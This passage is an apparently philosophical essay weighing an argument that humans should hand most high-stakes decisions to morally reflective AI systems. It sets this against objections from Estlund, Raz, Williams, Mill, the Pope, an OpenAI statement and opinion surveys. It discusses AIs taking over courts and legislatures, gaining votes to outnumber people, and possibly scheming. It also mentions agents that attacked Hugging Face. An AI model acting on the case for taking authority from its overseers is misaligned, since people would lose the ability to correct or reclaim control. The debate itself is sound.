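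All three standards assume that people keep some authority over how values develop. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually give up most of that authority through a handoff, in which they deliberately let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions.

The case for letting AI make decisions rests on virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution gave people limited compassion and honesty, while developers can try to build both into AI directly. Highly capable AI will bring hard problems, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in a race. Events may also move too fast for human deliberation. Bentham's Bulldog would already generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job. This preference seems premature, because a model's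 advice in conversation is weak evidence of how it acts when doing a task, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed.

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to examine moral arguments and change their priorities when the arguments are good, rather than preserve today's values. The writer's reason is that every earlier society made grave moral errors, and it would be surprising if ours were an exception. The writer expects people to ignore such arguments even if an AI explained them, just as many who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. The main examples are arguments about the suffering of wild animals and of future digital minds.

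Some of these questions would matter a great deal to a civilisation that could create new minds at will. Suppose it can support either a billion people with a welfare of 100 each or 200 billion with a welfare of 1 each. If only total welfare matters, the second option is twice as good, with a total of 200 billion rather than 100 billion. If a new life is good only when its welfare is above 10, so that 10 is subtracted from each person's welfare, the first option scores 90 billion and the second minus 1,800 billion. A civilisation that confidently chose the wrong theory could lose everything it was trying to achieve.

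Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of the best future, and that a future not guided by moral views would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise. The unguided future would then be worth less than 1% of the best. On those numbers, a handoff with a 5% chance of the best future and a 95% chance of a worthless one would be better than the unguided future. Someone who thought the unguided future would be half as good as the best would want the handoff to have a better than even chance of the best future. Much of the disagreement about handoff may therefore be about how much better the best future would be than a decent one.

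Bentham's Bulldog isn't recommending a 5% gamble, and lists conditions that AIs should meet first:

- People have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming.
- The AIs are good at philosophy and sometimes reach moral views that people don't hold.
- They remain willing to change their values.
- Their preferences are stable enough to change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question.
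- They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and then as advisers on larger matters.

The second condition is the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. But philosophers recognise good work most easily when it resembles their own, and the case for handoff depends on AIs being right where people are wrong. Another suggestion is to require AIs from several companies to agree before they take over. This would make it harder for one company to grab power, but models trained on much the same writing could make the same moral mistake.

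There also has to be an occasion for someone to apply the conditions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks one will arise even in a gradual handoff, because AIs would have to gain control of the legal system. But courts and legislatures could give up their judgement without ever voting to do so, like the councillors who ended up approving a nine-hundred-page budget in one evening.

One compromise would let people keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and run them by ordinary human values, while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. Few people have strong plans for distant galaxies, so most would lose little that they care about. Bentham's Bulldog admits that some might still be horrified by what the AIs did there. The human share would also be a small part of a much larger economy, so people could rely on it only if the AIs kept the deal or nearby territory was easy to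 defend.

### From deciding better to having the right to decide

Even if the AIs make better decisions, it doesn't follow that they are entitled to make them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, since someone can know more than others without having any right to give them orders. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the patient still has the right to refuse it.

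Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over AI decisions to an amateur's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The amateur would make the play worse. But both players want to win, and the result shows who was right. A council that vetoes AI agents' plan to close the library may object to the goal rather than doubt the agents' skill in reaching it. The comparison works better for technical decisions, such as how to keep a power grid stable.

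Other comparisons are closer. People already elect representatives to decide for them, keep children from voting, and let specialists choose which cancer treatments to develop. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that a system of government should be judged by the quality of its decisions and not by who makes them. But in each of these cases, the people affected keep some power or later gain it: voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up and get the vote, and patients can refuse the new treatment. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this, and wants an early handoff to include a legal way for people to take back control. That would help only if they still had the skill and the means to use it.

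Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, gave a more general account of when expertise justifies authority. Roughly, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by their own judgement. By this test, a wise agent has a stronger claim to authority than a foolish council. But Raz also required that the matter be one where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Few people mind if an agent sets the timing of traffic lights, for example, but many would object if it chose whom they married, even if the marriages were happier.

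Another argument against keeping control is that it would wrong digital minds. If most future minds are digital, a government run only by humans would exclude nearly everyone it affects. Bentham's Bulldog therefore suggests giving AIs political rights, which would eventually let them outvote people. If digital minds can suffer, ignoring their interests would be a serious wrong, and loyalty to humans wouldn't excuse it. But voting works badly for minds that can be copied. In a city of a million voters, whoever could afford to run two million copies of one agent would win every election. Another possible remedy is to protect digital minds by law without letting them vote, as we do with children.

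### Loyalty to humanity

The philosopher Bernard Williams considered a very similar question in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay about whether it is mere prejudice to care more about human beings because they are human. He was arguing against the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that how much a creature matters morally depends on its capacities, such as self-awareness, and not on its species.

Williams argues that the universe has no point of view from which anything is important or unimportant. People who favour humans therefore needn't claim that humans matter more in some cosmic sense, only that they matter more to us, the ones asking the question. The capacities Singer prefers, such as self-awareness, also matter to us and not to the universe. Williams thinks racism is different because racists who had to justify themselves offered false claims about intelligence or character, whereas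 "it's a human being" is already a reason to rescue someone from a burning building.

The essay comes closest to the case for handoff in a thought experiment. Benevolent, fair-minded aliens arrive with long experience of running peaceful societies. They find that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams doubts that the collaborators could stop there. If the aliens then concluded that this part of the universe would be better without us, the collaborators would see any reluctance as one more self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

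Singer's answer, according to Grau (2016) in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, is that he would say "I'm on the side that does what is right", even in the far-fetched case where a fair judge found that removing humanity was the only way to avoid much greater misery. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu concedes that people might resist out of self-interest. Grau, who defends Williams, replies that this sets aside the moral question of whether someone who rejects loyalty to humanity could justify resisting.

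Williams also argues against the idea of an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. He says anyone who really felt all of it would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that such an observer would feel the world's happiness too. Grau answers that no sane person could bear the suffering, whatever pleasure came with it. This may show that no human could live by the ideal, but it is a weaker objection to a machine, which might weigh everyone's suffering without feeling any of it.

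Williams shows that people could have a reason to refuse a handoff even if the AIs were better judges. Loyalty doesn't depend on superiority, and parents can be loyal to their children without thinking they are the best in the school. But loyalty has limits, as it does within families. Williams acknowledges the lies and violence that loyalty to a group often brings, and he counts concern for animals as part of a humane outlook. Grau deliberately leaves open how much being human should count. So loyalty may justify keeping a say in our future without justifying cruelty to digital minds.

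The aliens also differ from AI agents in that they arrive with their power already established, while people are still building the agents and can decide how much power to give them. Agents trained on human writing may share more of our peculiarities than any alien would, which could make some people feel that loyalty extends to them.

### Governing oneself and answering for the result

Human authority can be defended without appealing to the species. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself. The same may be true of cities. Suppose residents spend a year designing a bus network that is 10% slower than the one the agents proposed. They spend more time on the bus, but they have learned what their neighbours need, and the streets are partly their work.

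Mistakes can have practical value too. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help Fred with his boxes includes letting him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. Edwards (2025), who co-founded an institute on humans and AI, similarly wants systems that step back at the right times and leave room for people to choose. The stronger claim is that self-government is worth something in itself, even if it sometimes leads to worse results. If it were good only as practice, it would lose its value once the agents were reliably better and nobody needed to practise.

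It is hard to say how much worse an outcome people should accept in order to govern themselves. A slower bus is probably acceptable, but a famine isn't. It also matters who is harmed. Residents who choose a bad bus network mostly harm themselves, but people who run factory farms or neglect digital minds harm others, and the victims are no better off because people made the decision themselves. Self-government is therefore a good argument for leaving local matters to people, but a much weaker one for letting them decide the fate of everyone else. This fits fairly well with the compromise about nearby resources.

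Pope Leo XIV bases his case on responsibility. He told AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that machines are tools, not persons, and that people must never delegate certain decisions (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). He said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave anyone they harmed facing "a faceless entity".

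This argument would still apply if the machines made fewer mistakes. A man wrongly included in a list of military targets or a border-control database needs someone who can hear his case, correct the error and take the blame. An agent could hear the case and correct the error, perhaps faster than an official, but it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to take the blame, since it might not be harmed by being shut down.

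Companies complicate the argument, because they are already legal persons and often feel faceless to the people they harm. The law can still punish their managers, so legal personhood needn't remove human responsibility, though it can make the responsible people harder to find. Requiring a human signature doesn't guarantee responsibility. If councillors approve a budget they haven't had time to read, residents can blame them for its faults, but that doesn't improve the budget. The Pope's own words "effective" and "informed" require more than a person's approval of each decision.

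Some AI developers now reject handoff too, at least in public. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They say people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They propose limits on how far AI may surpass people, and say these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman had said earlier that month that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

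Bentham's Bulldog treats alignment as a condition for handing over control, while Altman and Brockman don't think alignment is enough. But their statement is a commitment by a company that still thinks it imperative to build smarter AI. It also doesn't specify which people would be in control, and a superintelligence controlled by only a few executives would technically be under human control.

### If human and machine values part

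If capable and apparently well-meaning agents still disagree with people about what matters after long reflection, what people should conclude depends partly on whether there are moral facts. Moral realists think there are, and that these facts hold whatever anyone believes, while anti-realists deny this.

| If this is true | A lasting disagreement means |
|---|---|
| There are moral facts, and anyone who understands them will care about them | At least one side has misunderstood something |
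| There are moral facts, but someone could understand them and not care | One side may know what is right and still not want it |
| There are no moral facts, but people would come to agree on reflection | The agents' view matters to people mainly as a forecast of their own |
| There are no moral facts, and people would go on disagreeing | Neither side need be mistaken, so they have to bargain or live apart |

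Bentham's Bulldog thinks handoff makes sense whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, the AIs should find them and people should follow, because a true moral claim describes what people ought to care about. If there are none, the AIs should pursue a compromise among the values people would hold on reflection. For example, if half of people would care only about total welfare, the AIs could act as though that view held half the seats in a parliament.

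Anthropic has adopted a similar sequence for Claude, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes. The company hopes that Claude will follow a universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow the consensus that would emerge from humanity's moral traditions as they grew in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it should follow ideals such as honesty and care for everyone affected, refined in ways that people committed to those ideals would accept. The second and third steps rely on people's endorsement, so they give human purposes more authority than the first does.

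Realism gives people a reason to listen to the agents, but not a way to know when to defer. Suppose people are right on 70% of yes-or-no moral questions, and the agents' mistakes are independent of theirs. If the agents are right 90% of the time, they are right in about 79% of disagreements. If they are right only 60% of the time, they are right in about 39%. Deferring would be wise only in the first case, and nobody has a list of correct answers that would show which case it is. Computers can check a mathematical proof line by line, but there is no such test for a surprising moral conclusion.

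Realism could also support human authority, because one of the moral facts might be that people have a right to govern themselves. In that case, agents that understood ethics would refuse to take over. Bentham's Bulldog uses a version of this point to defend the opposing view, saying that wise AIs would notice if disenfranchising people were wrong. But anyone who expects them to notice should also expect them to decline some of the power they are offered.

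Williams would deny that moral facts could bind people from outside in this way. As Grau explains, he held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead her to it from what she already cares about. Reasoning and imagination can greatly change what she cares about. But if no amount of sound reasoning would make people want the future the agents recommend, then on his view they have no reason to want it. Grau adds that if reasons of the kind Williams rejected do exist, one of them might be a reason to care about humanity.

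Under anti-realism, human values can't be objectively wrong, but they have no objective support either. The same is true of the agents' values. People would still have good reason to protect what they care about, and to do so while they have the power to bargain. Of the four cases in the table, only the first gives much support to the claim that people should yield because the agents have thought harder, and even then people would need to know that the agents had thought well.

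### What people say they want

In early 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they supported reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour. In China, 75% of respondents were in favour, while 60% of the Americans were against.

This is surprisingly strong support for something like handoff, but the question combined two proposals. Anyone who wanted fewer politicians had a reason to agree, whatever they thought of AI. The sample averaged about 250 people per country, so a national figure could easily be off by six percentage points. The survey also came before ChatGPT, when most respondents had probably never talked with a capable AI system.

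In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults, and 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. In a separate survey of 1,013 AI experts, 57% wanted the same. These answers are compatible with the earlier ones, because someone can want control over her own medical records and still prefer an algorithm to her member of parliament. Pew did not ask either group whether people should be able to take power back from an AI, which matters more for the test of responsiveness.

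Such surveys are most informative before a handoff, because afterwards the agents would produce much of what people read about the agents. Even an assistant that suggests a few words can shift opinion. Suppose a city doesn't know whether its budget system is good, so it puts the chance at 50%. If residents have independent news, perhaps 90% of good systems and only 20% of bad ones would get high approval. High approval would then raise the chance to about 82%. If the system writes the news and 80% of bad systems would get high approval too, the same result would raise the chance only to about 53%.

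Surveying more residents wouldn't help, because the fault lies in where they get their information. The city could learn more by comparing groups. It might pay human reporters to cover the budget for a few randomly chosen districts, give residents there time to question the officials, and then ask everyone in the city the same question. It would have to start while it still had reporters who could read a budget without the agents' help.
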